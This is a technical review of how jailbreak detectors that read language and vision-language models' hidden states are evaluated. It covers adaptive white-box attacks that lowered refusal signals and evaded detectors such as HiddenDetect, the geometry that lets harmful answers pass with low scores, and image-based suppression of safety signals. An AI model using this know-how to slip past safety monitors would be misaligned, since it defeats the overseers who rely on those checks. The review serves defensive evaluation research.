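Some researchers estimate the undetected success rate by multiplying ASR by (1 − TPR). This is correct if success and detection are independent, but they may not be. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts, of which 60 obtain harmful output, and the detector flags 50 of the 100. The product is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The same totals are compatible with very different outcomes:

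| | Successes flagged | Successes missed | Failures flagged | Failures missed | Undetected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector mostly flags successes | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 0.10 |
| Success and detection are independent | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0.30 |
| Detector mostly flags failures | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 0.50 |

In general, the undetected success rate $U$ can lie anywhere in the range

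$$\max(0,\ \text{ASR} - \text{TPR}) \;\le\; U \;\le\; \min(\text{ASR},\ 1 - \text{TPR})$$

For a detector of refusal words, the true rate could well be above the product. An attempt that leaves a strong refusal signal is more likely both to be flagged and to end in a refusal, so the detector would tend to catch attempts that were going to fail anyway. Garbled images push the true rate below the product, since they may evade the detector and still fail.

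Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, use the product and call it a joint probability. For one detector in their tests, which caught only 4% of attacks while 81% succeeded, the assumption hardly matters, because the true rate has to be between 0.77 and 0.81. For another, with an ASR of 0.72 and a TPR of 0.76, the product is 0.17 but the true rate could be anything from 0 to 0.24. The product is thus least reliable for the detectors that catch a substantial share of attacks. (It would be exact if the researchers computed TPR over successful attempts only.)

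Counting joint outcomes directly avoids this problem and takes little extra work. The evaluator runs the detector and the model on the same finished input, lets the model answer even if the detector flags it, and records both results. Derya and Sunar count this way, although they call the joint result ASR. The success rate also depends on the denominator. In their strongest setting against the original detector, the attack produced a candidate for 88 of 100 prompts, and 53.4% of those candidates succeeded undetected, which is 47% of the original prompts.

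### Setting the threshold in advance

Evaluators should set the threshold on harmless data, at a false positive rate the operator could accept, and keep it fixed when they test attacks. They should then measure the actual false positive rate on other harmless data. If evaluators choose the threshold after seeing the attack scores, they can put it wherever it best separates that attack from the harmless inputs, which an operator can't do because an operator has to choose the threshold before the attack arrives.

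Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting at least the TPR at 1% FPR. Even that rate may be too high for a large service, since a million harmless requests a day would produce 10,000 false alarms. AUROC doesn't show how well a detector performs at a low FPR. If 2% of harmless inputs score above every attack and the rest score below every attack, the AUROC is 0.98, but a threshold that allows only 1% false positives catches no attacks. LoD had a milder version of this problem on flowchart images.

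An informed attacker can cause the same failure deliberately. If 5% of harmless inputs exceed the threshold and the attacker gets every attack to score just below it, the attacks still score higher than almost 95% of harmless inputs. The AUROC is then about 0.95, even though the detector misses every attack and its TPR is zero.

The set of harmless prompts used to choose the threshold also has to be large enough. Zhang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts, and the detectors then flagged 3% to 9% of the harmless prompts in the adaptive test. Chance could explain much of that spread, because only ten prompts lay above each threshold, and at 1% there would have been only two. A larger sample of the wrong kind of data doesn't help, as Azov and colleagues found when they tested SALLIE on images from other datasets.

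### Failed attacks and hidden gradients

Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten of the detectors they studied, but not always at the first attempt. One detector ran the classifier repeatedly with random variations and flagged images that got inconsistent labels. It still caught 60% of the images from the first attack they designed for it. They found that their measure of progress had guided the search poorly, and with a better one, 98% of the attacks succeeded. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have seemed fairly robust. It did offer some protection, since on one dataset the attacker had to make changes about five times as large as for the unprotected classifier, though people still couldn't see them.

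Athalye and colleagues identified gradient masking as a common reason that attacks fail against defenses that aren't robust. A defense can make the gradients used to optimize an attack image useless, for example by rounding values or adding randomness, without removing the images that defeat it. Of nine defenses presented at a major 2018 conference with claims of white-box robustness, seven depended on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially.

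Sometimes the original paper already contained evidence that its attack was too weak. One team reported that its defended classifier stayed 80% accurate under white-box attack but only 67% accurate on images made to attack a different model. An attacker with full access can do everything a less informed one can, so the white-box attack must have been too weak. A stronger one reduced accuracy to 30%. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of masked gradients, such as random changes to the image succeeding where gradient-based attacks fail, or attacks succeeding no more often when larger changes are allowed. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defense can mask its gradients without showing any of the usual signs.

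These checks matter for hidden-state detectors too, especially those such as SALLIE whose scores change in jumps. However, the check that an attack reaches 100% success when it can change a picture without limit doesn't carry over directly. Such an attack should always fool an image classifier, because the attacker can replace the picture with one of something else, so a lower success rate means the test is faulty. With a VLM and a detector, success isn't guaranteed, because there may be no image that both obtains harmful output and gets a low score. A substitute is to check that the attack obtains harmful output when the detector is off, and that it beats a deliberately weakened detector. Carlini and colleagues recommend both kinds of check for new attacks. If an attack fails either one, we can learn little about the real detector from its results.

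By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with an adaptive test, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still defeated all thirteen they examined, using existing techniques. Many of the researchers who proposed these defenses had reused an attack designed for an earlier defense, or had pursued a goal that didn't closely track whether the attack succeeded. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing can't be fully automated. So when a paper on a jailbreak detector reports an adaptive attack, readers still need to know how the researchers fitted the attack to the detector and what else they tried.

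### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers testing language-model defenses largely ignored this experience. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that most used fixed collections of old jailbreaks or ran standard attacks with little compute. When they adapted their own attacks to twelve defenses, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, see a direct parallel between newer methods that look for signs of harm in a language model's internal representations and the image detectors that failed in 2017. The parallel is a reason to suspect that the newer methods will also fail, but it isn't proof, because a jailbreak has to do more than change a label.

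The strongest attackers are also different for text than for images. Text is discrete, so gradients are much less useful than they are for pixels. In a selected set of cases, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a contest collectively succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues therefore want human testers to get full details of the defense. An attacker targeting a VLM can optimize the pixels and also rely on human ingenuity for the wording and the scene, so a test that uses only one of these methods could miss the stronger attack.

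Independent tests of defenses may also be rarer than before. Other researchers later broke more than 50 published defenses of image classifiers, but *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that the same is unlikely to happen for language models because of the resources needed to attack them. The adaptive test in a detector's own paper may therefore be the only one it gets.

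### Who decides what is harmful

Whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgment, and most researchers leave the decision to another language model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares the verdicts of such judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from attacks on four text models. One automatic judge had already labeled all of these responses harmful, but the human labelers agreed on only 1,437 (22%). On a balanced selection, four other judges did little better than chance.

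These cases were hard because the researchers had excluded every response the first judge considered harmless, including obvious refusals. The judges would probably score better on a full set of responses. But ASR counts the responses that a judge calls harmful, so the errors can still inflate it badly. In one comparison, the attack with the highest apparent ASR had the lowest after correction for the judge's errors.

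Rando and colleagues also note a risk with defenses that filter outputs in much the same way as the judge. Such a defense blocks the answers that the judge would have counted as harmful, and the judge may also miss the harmful answers that get through. A detector that reads hidden states before the model answers is less exposed to this risk, unless its training labels came from a similar judge.

People can check the most important cases in a joint count by hand. If 500 attempts produce 40 answers that the judge calls harmful and the detector missed, reviewers can read all 40, along with a sample of the answers the judge passed. They also need a definition of harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions wouldn't have worked. A stricter definition would give an attacker less credit for images that make the model try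 to comply but produce confused answers.

### How much the attacker may do

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually limit how much each pixel value can change, often to 8 out of 255. The limit keeps a picture of a cat looking like a cat, so its original label stays correct. Rando and colleagues observe that jailbreaks have no such natural limit, because harmful output is a failure whatever the input looked like. A user attacking a chat service can upload any image. A limit still makes sense if the image has to look innocent, for instance because a person will see it first, and it helps researchers compare detectors. A good test would therefore report attack success at several limits and with no limit, because resisting small changes does not show that a detector resists larger ones. It would also state whether the attacker could change the text.

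Limits on an attacker's computing power are harder to defend. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense isn't more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues don't count a defense as secure if an attacker can break it with a day on a cluster of graphics processors. The extra computation may still deter some attackers, so it is worth reporting separately. Evaluators can check whether they stopped an attack too soon by doubling the effort. If the success rate rises, the earlier figure was too low. Results also depend on the attack software. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a standard comparison meant to find the implementations that best expose a model's weaknesses.

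Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chances. If each try has a 2% chance of undetected success and the tries are independent, 50 tries give a 64% chance of at least one success. An operator could suspend an account after several flags, but that wouldn't stop a white-box attacker who practices on a private copy of the system. More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success in 100 harmless answers. Evaluators should therefore state how many tries the attacker had per request, and should not treat the first answer that a judge labels harmful as proof of success.

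When evaluators use several attacks, they should count a request as a success for the attacker if any of the attacks works on it. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the requests, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every request.

Finally, small tests can't support claims of very low risk. Seven undetected successes in 100 requests are compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 14%. With no successes in 100 requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and an evaluator would need around 300 requests without a success to lower that limit to near 1%. These ranges account only for chance in which requests were sampled. A stronger attack could succeed more often, and testing more requests with a weak attack would not measure that risk.

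## What happened when text attacks were aimed at the detectors

In June 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested HiddenDetect against an attacker with white-box access to both the model and the detector. HiddenDetect caught 4% of the attacks on one text model and practically none on another, while most of the attacks obtained harmful output. Three other detectors that rely on a model's internal signals also did badly. None of the attacks used images, but the test is the most direct evidence of how well HiddenDetect's score works when an attacker tries to lower it.

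### Four detectors and two models

Of the other detectors, SaP learns a polytope, a region with many flat faces, that represents safe inputs, and flags an input if its features at layer 20 fall outside that region. HSF is a small classifier that takes the hidden state of the final token as input. GradSafe, the strongest competitor in HiddenDetect's original tests, compares a prompt's gradients with a pattern typical of unsafe prompts, so it uses an internal signal but not the hidden states.

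Zhang and colleagues ran the tests on two open text models, Llama2-7B and Vicuna-7B. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts, then tested the detector on 500 other harmless prompts and 500 attacks. They adapted the attack to each detector separately.

| Model | Detector | ASR | TPR | FPR | Undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | HiddenDetect | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
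| Llama2-7B | SaP | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama2-7B | HSF | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Llama2-7B | GradSafe | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Vicuna-7B | HiddenDetect | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Vicuna-7B | SaP | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Vicuna-7B | HSF | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Vicuna-7B | GradSafe | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.81 |

The last column is the product of ASR and (1 − TPR), so it is approximate. On Llama2, the true rate could be from 0.39 to 0.67 for HSF and from 0.45 to 0.57 for GradSafe. In the other rows, the uncertainty is at most a few percentage points.

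The figures may still understate what this attacker could do. Zhang and colleagues tried several versions of the attack on each detector and reported the one with the highest ASR. Another version might have produced slightly fewer harmful answers but escaped detection more often.

In six of the eight tests, the detector flagged harmless prompts more often than attacks. HiddenDetect on Llama2 flagged about 45 of the 500 harmless prompts and about 20 of the 500 attacks. An operator might also flag suspiciously low scores, but an attacker who knew this could aim for an ordinary score.

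Much of the remaining protection on Llama2 came from the model itself. SaP detected none of the attacks on Llama2, yet 38% of them failed to produce harmful output. Vicuna gave harmful answers more readily, and the average undetected success rate rose from 0.60 on Llama2 to 0.88 on Vicuna. Models like Vicuna most need a detector, but all four detectors were practically useless on it against this attacker.

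### Detection before the attacker adapted

HiddenDetect had a TPR of 0.83 at a 5% false positive rate against the ordinary version of the same attack, which was made without regard to the detector. Against the version aimed at the detector, its TPR was 0.04 on Llama2 and 0.00 on Vicuna. The size of the drop on each model is unclear because the tables that give the 0.83 do not name the model. HiddenDetect performed very differently on the two, with an AUROC against the ordinary attack of 0.786 on Llama2 and 0.954 on Vicuna.

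HiddenDetect's TPR was 0.83 at a 5% false positive rate and 0.88 at 10%, so its AUROC in that comparison must be at least about 0.86. If the harmless prompts were the same in both tests, this is consistent with its AUROC on Vicuna but not on Llama2. However, GradSafe's TPR in the same comparison was 0.71, which by similar reasoning is consistent with its AUROC on Llama2 (0.904) but not on Vicuna (0.601). The two comparisons therefore probably differ in their harmless prompts or mix results from different models, so it is safer not to assign the 0.83 to either model.

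The AUROCs are enough to show that HiddenDetect performed much worse against adapted attacks on Vicuna, where it separated ordinary attacks from harmless prompts well but caught almost none of the adapted ones. GradSafe also performed much worse on Llama2. A TPR of zero is still a failure in the other cases, but some of these failures are less informative because the detectors were already weak. On Vicuna, SaP, HSF and GradSafe had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.61 against the ordinary attack, not far above guessing.

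HiddenDetect's earlier performance also depended on tolerating a fair number of false alarms. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 52% of the ordinary attacks, and at 0.1% it caught 3%. A service that could accept only a few false alarms per thousand requests would have had little protection even against attacks that didn't try to evade the detector.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the operator cannot recover by changing the threshold, because the detectors miss adapted attacks and also flag harmless prompts that contain sensitive words. The false alarms are strong evidence against HSF, which flagged 32% of such prompts, but weak evidence against HiddenDetect, which flagged 6%. A better reason is that HiddenDetect's threshold already excluded more harmless prompts than attacks. Lowering it enough to catch most of the attacks would probably flag many more ordinary requests, and the attacker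 could then adapt the attacks to score below the new threshold.

### How a low score can go with a harmful answer

A model can show almost no sign of refusing in its middle layers and still understand a harmful request well enough to answer it. This is partly because HiddenDetect measures very little of what a hidden state contains, and the rest can vary freely without changing the score much.

Take one layer, and let $x$ be the hidden state at the final position. In both of these models it has 4,096 numbers. HiddenDetect multiplies $x$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get the vocabulary scores, then adds up the scores of its twenty words. Both steps are linear, so together they amount to a dot product with one fixed vector, $u$, and the layer's score is

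$$F = \frac{x \cdot u}{\sqrt{20}\,\|xW_U\|}, \qquad u = W_U r$$

Here $r$ is the refusal vector, so $u$ is the sum of the twenty columns of $W_U$ for the listed words. The numerator depends only on how far $x$ extends in the direction of $u$, so changes in the 4,095 directions perpendicular to $u$ don't affect it. Such changes can affect the denominator, but that is also just one number, which measures the overall size of the vocabulary scores.

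Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the detector measured the first. The states (0.1, 3) and (0.1, −3) would get the same score. Dividing by length, as a cosine does, wouldn't separate them, because both have a length of about 3 and would score about 0.033. But the later layers might turn the first state into a harmful answer and the second into a harmless one.

HiddenDetect applies its threshold only to a total across fourteen layers, so it places one condition on fourteen hidden states. Adding conditions doesn't necessarily stop attacks. SaP checks every face of its polytope but still failed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the large amount of freedom that remains even when every check is satisfied.

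Free directions alone do not guarantee that an attack exists. The attacker controls the prompt, not the hidden state, and there may be no prompt that produces both a low score and a harmful answer. If every harmful answer required a large component along $u$, HiddenDetect would be very hard to evade. The adapted attacks are evidence against such a requirement in Llama2 and Vicuna, since many prompts produced harmful answers with low scores.

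HiddenDetect reads the hidden state at the final position, where Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states reflect acceptance or refusal more than harm. A harmful request that the model is about to answer may therefore resemble a harmless one there, even if an earlier position still carries evidence of harm.

A jailbreak can also lower a model's harm signal while its refusal signal stays active. Chua and colleagues found this when they compared three kinds of existing jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B. Requests reworded by another model had this effect, while prompts that gave the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. Requests disguised as code lowered both. Because the model gave harmful answers to the reworded requests even though its refusal signal was active, that signal does not reliably show that a model will refuse.

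The depth of the reading matters too. In Chua and colleagues' analysis, the directions for harm and refusal were most alike around layer 12 and diverged most in layers 20 to 28. HiddenDetect's range, layers 16 to 29, includes nearly all of the layers where one signal is a poor substitute for the other. (The comparison is only approximate, because the models are different and HiddenDetect's direction comes from a word list.)

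The harm-related words on that list could have kept the score up, but they didn't do so often enough to prevent the detector from failing. Either the attacks also lowered those words' scores, or the words contributed too little to the total.

Jiang and colleagues found that existing jailbreak prompts reduced the total refusal signal, although nobody had designed them to evade HiddenDetect. This usual effect of a jailbreak also helps an attacker who wants a low refusal score.

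### Whether the signal causes refusal

A signal can accompany refusal without causing it. If HiddenDetect's score is such a signal, an attacker might be able to lower it with little effect on the model's answer.

Jiang and colleagues' layer-scaling experiment is relevant but inconclusive. Scaling layers 16 to 29 by 1.2 raised LLaVA's rejections of harmless requests from 33 to 49. Scaling only layers 16 to 22 gave 39 rejections, and scaling only layers 23 to 29 gave 44. Both halves of the range therefore seem to contribute to refusal, the later half more so.

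However, multiplying a layer's weights changes everything the layer computes, including much that is unrelated to the twenty words. The experiment also did not include layers outside the range, so it does not establish that these layers have a special effect. The results support a causal role for the layers in excessive refusal, but they do not show that the measured signal itself produces refusals, or that it does so for harmful requests.

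A more direct test would change only the signal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports such a test for a closely related signal, the difference between a model's average hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts. Removing this direction from every layer and position largely disabled refusal on a set of 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. Derya and Sunar point out that HiddenDetect instead builds its direction from vocabulary words. The result therefore makes it more plausible that HiddenDetect's signal plays a causal role, but does not demonstrate it.

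Even a proven causal role might not help the detector much, because suppressing the signal would then serve both of the attacker's goals. The goals conflict only if the model needs the signal to produce the harmful answer, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it needs a refusal signal. Harm recognition is a better candidate, but disguising requests as code weakened that signal too, at least while the model was reading the prompt.

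*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later described several refusal directions rather than a single one. They influence refusal independently, meaning that removing one barely changes how strongly the model represents the others. Each new direction tended to have a weaker effect than the ones before it. The researchers suggest that the search had become harder or that models have only a limited number of such directions.

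*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven categories of refusal and finds a different direction for each. Pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles. At a similarity of 0.5, a shift of one unit along one direction produces a shift of only half a unit along the other, so a detector fitted to one kind of refusal may respond weakly to another. But steering the model with different directions had similar effects, which the researchers explain by a shared core of refusal features combined with others specific to each category.

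Several independent routes to refusal make the attacker's task harder, because lowering one score may not be enough to get an answer. But they also mean that a detector with one fixed word list monitors only part of the refusal behavior. The added difficulty was evidently too small to stop most of the attacks on HiddenDetect.

### How far to trust the results

Zhang and colleagues were testing rivals to their own detector, so they had an incentive to make the other four look bad. That incentive is less reason to doubt a successful attack than a failed one, because a prompt that obtains harmful output without being flagged has evaded the detector whatever their motives. The incentive matters more when they claim that their own detector is robust, and it would also matter more if they had relied on some indirect measure to show that the rivals withstood attack poorly.

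The setup could still have introduced bias or error. A lenient judge of harmful output could have inflated the ASRs, and therefore the undetected success rates, but it could not have lowered the TPRs. Zhang and colleagues also kept HiddenDetect's published layers, 16 to 29, which Jiang and colleagues had selected for LLaVA. Those layers may not be the best for Llama2, which could partly explain the detector's lower AUROC on that model.

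The choice of layers is a less convincing explanation for the result on Vicuna. The version of LLaVA that Jiang and colleagues used contains a Vicuna-7B language model, which LLaVA's developers trained further to handle images. With the same layers, HiddenDetect did well against ordinary attacks on Vicuna but caught almost none of the adapted ones.

Llama2 and Vicuna date from 2023 and are small by current standards, but HiddenDetect did worse on the newer Llama3-8B. Its average AUROC across ten existing text attacks was 0.584 on Llama3-8B, compared with 0.776 on Llama2 and 0.895 on Vicuna. Against one of those attacks its AUROC on Llama3-8B was 0.088, meaning harmless prompts almost always scored higher than the attacks. Selecting new layers for Llama3 might have helped. Better safety training might also produce refusal signals that are stronger or harder to separate from the model's understanding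 of a request.

Tests of other detectors on somewhat newer models gave similar results. JBShield checks Llama-3-8B's hidden states for two concepts. Its designers reported an average attack success rate of 0%, but Derya and Sunar found that white-box attacks succeeded 46.2% of the time on average. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports that an informed attacker reduced the recall of a single-layer prompt-injection detector on Qwen3-4B from 1.00 to 0.48 at a 5% false positive rate.

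The problem was also known before HiddenDetect came out. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that informed attackers could often reduce a harm detector's recall from 100% to zero while keeping a 90% jailbreak rate, although evading detection made a model worse at a complex coding task. The coding result suggests that evasion may degrade a model's answers more when the harmful task is difficult, and an ASR that counts any harmful answer as a success might not reflect that loss of quality.

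All of these models have eight billion parameters or fewer, so the newer results only partly address the objection about old and small models. These results make it unlikely that the weakness is limited to Llama2 and Vicuna, but they are poor evidence about models many times larger.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their measurements. They argue that earlier detectors fail because they examine hidden states at one fixed depth and so miss how a prompt's representation changes from layer to layer. This describes SaP and HSF fairly well, but not HiddenDetect, which reads fourteen consecutive layers and still had the highest undetected success rate of the four on Llama2.

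Derya and Sunar describe HiddenDetect's limitation more accurately, noting that it takes readings from several layers but reduces them to a single score, which loses the pattern across layers. An attacker only has to lower that score, even if the pattern stays unusual. HiddenDetect's failure shows that reading many layers is not enough, but it doesn't show whether a detector that used the pattern would be harder to evade.

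Attackers limited to text probably had a harder task in one respect, because pixels can be adjusted much more finely than words. If pixel changes can lower the same signals while preserving the harmful request, the text results may understate the risk for a VLM.

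## Whether images can suppress the safety signal too

Jailbreak images can weaken a VLM's refusal signal even when they aren't designed to fool a detector. It is less clear how much further an informed attacker could weaken that signal. Researchers have published only a few tests of images aimed at defenses that use a VLM's internal signals, and those defenses did much better than HiddenDetect did on text.

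### A later and weaker refusal signal

Jiang and colleagues measured HiddenDetect's refusal signal, layer by layer, for four kinds of harmful request: a direct text request, a direct text request with a matching generated picture, a text jailbreak, and a jailbreak with a generated picture. The signal was strongest across the layers for the two direct requests. For text jailbreaks, it was weaker through the early and middle layers and peaked later. It peaked later still for jailbreaks with a generated picture. The model gave harmful answers more often when the signal peaked later.

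Jiang and colleagues suggest that a VLM first has to combine the picture with the text, much as a language model has to work out what an indirectly worded prompt is asking for. This would leave fewer layers for the refusal signal to build up in.

Images could plausibly suppress the safety signal, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. Direct requests kept a strong signal even with a matching picture, so a picture alone doesn't seem to weaken it. The signal weakened when the request was also indirect. Jiang and colleagues show the delay as a set of curves, without reporting its average size or how much it varies between requests. Late peaks are also only correlated with harmful answers, and a well-disguised request might cause both.

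The safety signal also weakens in the layers near the output. Jiang and colleagues compared typographic jailbreaks with harmless inputs in LLaVA-1.6-7B and found that the two groups were furthest apart at layers 22 to 24. At the final layer, many of the jailbreaks had lower refusal scores than harmless inputs.

### A shift toward answering

Wei and colleagues looked at the whole hidden state instead of a list of words. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B on 3,000 harmless inputs and 7,290 openly harmful requests, all with images, and found that harmless, refused and answered requests form three separate groups. In LLaVA's hidden states at layer 19, the direction of greatest variation separated harmless from harmful inputs, and the direction of second-greatest variation separated refused from answered requests.

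To measure how far an image pushes a request toward being answered, Wei and colleagues defined a jailbreak direction, $d$. It is a vector of length 1 that points from the average state of refused requests to the average state of answered ones. If $h$ is the hidden state with the image and $h_{\text{text}}$ is the state for the same text without it, the normalized jailbreak-related shift is

$$\tilde{s} = \frac{(h - h_{\text{text}}) \cdot d}{\|h - h_{\text{text}}\|}$$

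This is a cosine, so it equals 1 if the image moves the state exactly along $d$ and 0 if the movement is at right angles to $d$. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, the image changes it by (3, 4), and $d$ is (1, 0). The change has length 5 and extends 3 units along $d$, so the shift is 3/5, or 0.6.

The shift was typically above 0.3 for successful jailbreaks and below 0.1 for harmless inputs. Two random directions in LLaVA's 4,096-dimensional hidden states usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so a shift of 0.3 is substantial. The shift and the ASR rose together when Wei and colleagues covered generated pictures with less visual noise, which left more of the harmful subject visible. Both were also higher for pictures that matched the request more closely, even among five pictures made for the same request.

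Wei and colleagues then edited the hidden states to test whether the jailbreak direction affects the model's behavior. On HADES, a collection of harmful requests with images, LLaVA's ASR was 84.9%. Removing the shift the image caused along the jailbreak direction lowered the ASR to 12.4%, while removing an equally large shift along a random direction left it at 84.2%. They also shifted the hidden states of refused requests along the jailbreak direction, which led LLaVA to answer between 68% and 80% of those requests. When they used a random direction instead, LLaVA answered at most 1.6%.

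This is stronger causal evidence than HiddenDetect's layer-scaling experiment, which changed everything the layers computed. But Wei and colleagues didn't calculate HiddenDetect's score, so we don't know how the shift affects it. A shift away from the refused requests would probably lower it.

A detector that tracks the difference between harmless and harmful inputs might do better, since the answered requests stayed on the harmful side. But the harmless and harmful inputs came from different datasets, so some of that separation could reflect style or subject.

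Newer models resist ordinary jailbreak images much better than older ones. On HADES images that combine a generated picture with lettering, the attack success rate was 84.9% for LLaVA-1.5, 14.9% for Qwen2-VL and 2.4% for Qwen3-VL. An attacker who optimizes images for one of the newer models might still succeed considerably more often.

### Images optimized against the model alone

Two of the attacks in the LoD tests used images optimized to obtain harmful answers. One changed only the image, and the other also changed the text. In the first version of their paper, Liang and colleagues reported that on LLaVA, LoD's AUROC was 1.0000 for both attacks, while GradSafe's was 0.056 for the attack on image and text. The table gives the results from the later version, which used MM-Vet v2 for the harmless inputs.

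| Model | What the attack changed | LoD | HiddenDetect | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Image | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.533 |
| LLaVA | Image and text | 0.976 | 0.837 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Image | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.979 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Image and text | 0.989 | 0.720 | 0.944 |
| CogVLM | Image | 0.994 | 0.888 | 0.767 |
| CogVLM | Image and text | 0.992 | 0.873 | 0.658 |

GradSafe's AUROC of 0.056 means it scored the harmless input higher than the attack in about 94% of comparisons. The attack wasn't designed to evade GradSafe, which detected it well on Qwen2.5-VL, so an attack can apparently reverse a detector's signal on one model without targeting that detector.

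The attacks weren't aimed at LoD either, so its high scores come from a static test. Liang and colleagues argue that attacks aimed at the output leave traces in the intermediate layers, but these attacks weren't designed to remove them. The test doesn't show whether an attacker who knew about LoD could remove the traces and still get a harmful answer.

HiddenDetect did much worse in another static test. Gan and colleagues used a different set of optimized images and allowed each detector at most 5% false positives. HiddenDetect caught 34% of the images on LLaVA-1.5 and 61% on Janus-Pro, another open VLM. Every image had already produced a harmful answer, so about two thirds of the successful attacks on LLaVA-1.5 went undetected, although nobody had designed them to evade HiddenDetect. The AUROC of 0.968 in the table comes from a newer version of LLaVA, a different attack and different harmless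 inputs, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Gan and colleagues' own detector caught 94% of the images on LLaVA and 85% on Janus-Pro, though it had not been trained on that kind of attack. Those rates depended on varied training attacks. When it was trained only on typographic attacks, it caught just 52% on LLaVA and 78% on Janus-Pro.

Hidden states are also of limited use to a detector that isn't told which part of them concerns safety. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) trained a general anomaly detector on LLaVA-1.5's final-layer states for harmless inputs. Blocking the inputs it flagged reduced the ASRs of two kinds of optimized image only from 51% to 33% and from 56% to 35%. The final layer may be a poor choice because HiddenDetect's signal fades there.

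### Why images might be easier or harder than text

The main reason to expect images to help an informed attacker is that they allow finer control than text. An attacker can adjust 338,688 numbers in an image at LLaVA-1.5's input size (336 × 336 pixels with three color values each), each with 256 possible values, compared with only 50 tokens in a 50-token prompt.

Fine control over pixels has not always produced a stronger attack. In Yeon and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5, harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench had an ASR of 38% with no attack. Optimized images raised this to between 51% and 56%, while images with plain lettering raised it to 84%. The optimized images had limits on how much each pixel could change, so an attacker without those limits might do better.

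The image encoder may be an obstacle because it passes on only some of the information in the pixels, and a change it ignores can't affect the language model. But the success of optimized images shows that useful changes do get through, and a white-box attacker can compute gradients through the encoder.

Resizing and compression discard fine detail, which could stop a carefully adjusted image from working. They protect less well if the attacker knows exactly which steps the operator applies, since the attacker can then test images on a copy of the whole system. Unpredictable processing would be harder for the attacker to plan for.

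The typed text also constrains the attacker, because an image can't change it. If the text is openly harmful, the image has to change how the model represents it. Wei and colleagues show that images can often do this well enough to get an answer. An attacker can also keep the text vague and put the harmful content in the image, although the model may find a vague request harder to interpret.

A detector may also read many layers, in which case the image has to suppress the safety signal in all of them while still producing a harmful answer. A change that weakens the signal in one layer can carry through to the next, which may make this easier. HiddenDetect uses fourteen layers and still failed against text attacks. The informed attacker in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* did less damage to a single-layer detector, although the two tests used different models and attacks.

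| Consideration | Who it should help | What these studies measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fine control over pixels | Attacker | Success in obtaining harmful answers, but no comparison of image and text attacks on the same detector |
| The encoder's limits | Defender | No direct measurement of their effect on evasion |
| Resizing and compression | Defender | No measurement with images aimed at a detector |
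| Text the image can't change | Defender | The effect of images on openly harmful requests, mostly without an informed attacker |
| Several layers to satisfy | Defender | Informed attacks on text, but no image test that varied the number of layers |

The table doesn't settle whether the attacker or the defender has the overall advantage. The attacker's advantage seems more dependable when the attacker has white-box access, because they can account for the encoder and the resizing in advance. The text and the layers may force the attacker to trade off getting an answer against avoiding detection, but that depends on what the detector measures.

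### Images aimed at the defense

Gan and colleagues ran the only published white-box test found for a detector that uses a VLM's hidden states to flag images, but they did not report how often attacks succeeded undetected. The papers on HiddenDetect, LoD and SALLIE contain no such test, and neither does the main text of Hua and colleagues' paper on RCS, so the test in which HiddenDetect failed on text has no image counterpart.

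Two tests of related defenses help fill the gap. Wei and colleagues' JRS-Rem corrects hidden states instead of flagging inputs. When the jailbreak-related part of the shift caused by an image exceeds a threshold, JRS-Rem removes that part and lets the model answer. Wei and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of LLaVA-1.5 and the defense, and tested image patches on 100 HADES examples. The attack success rate reached 14% at most, compared with 12% for a patch made without regard to the defense.

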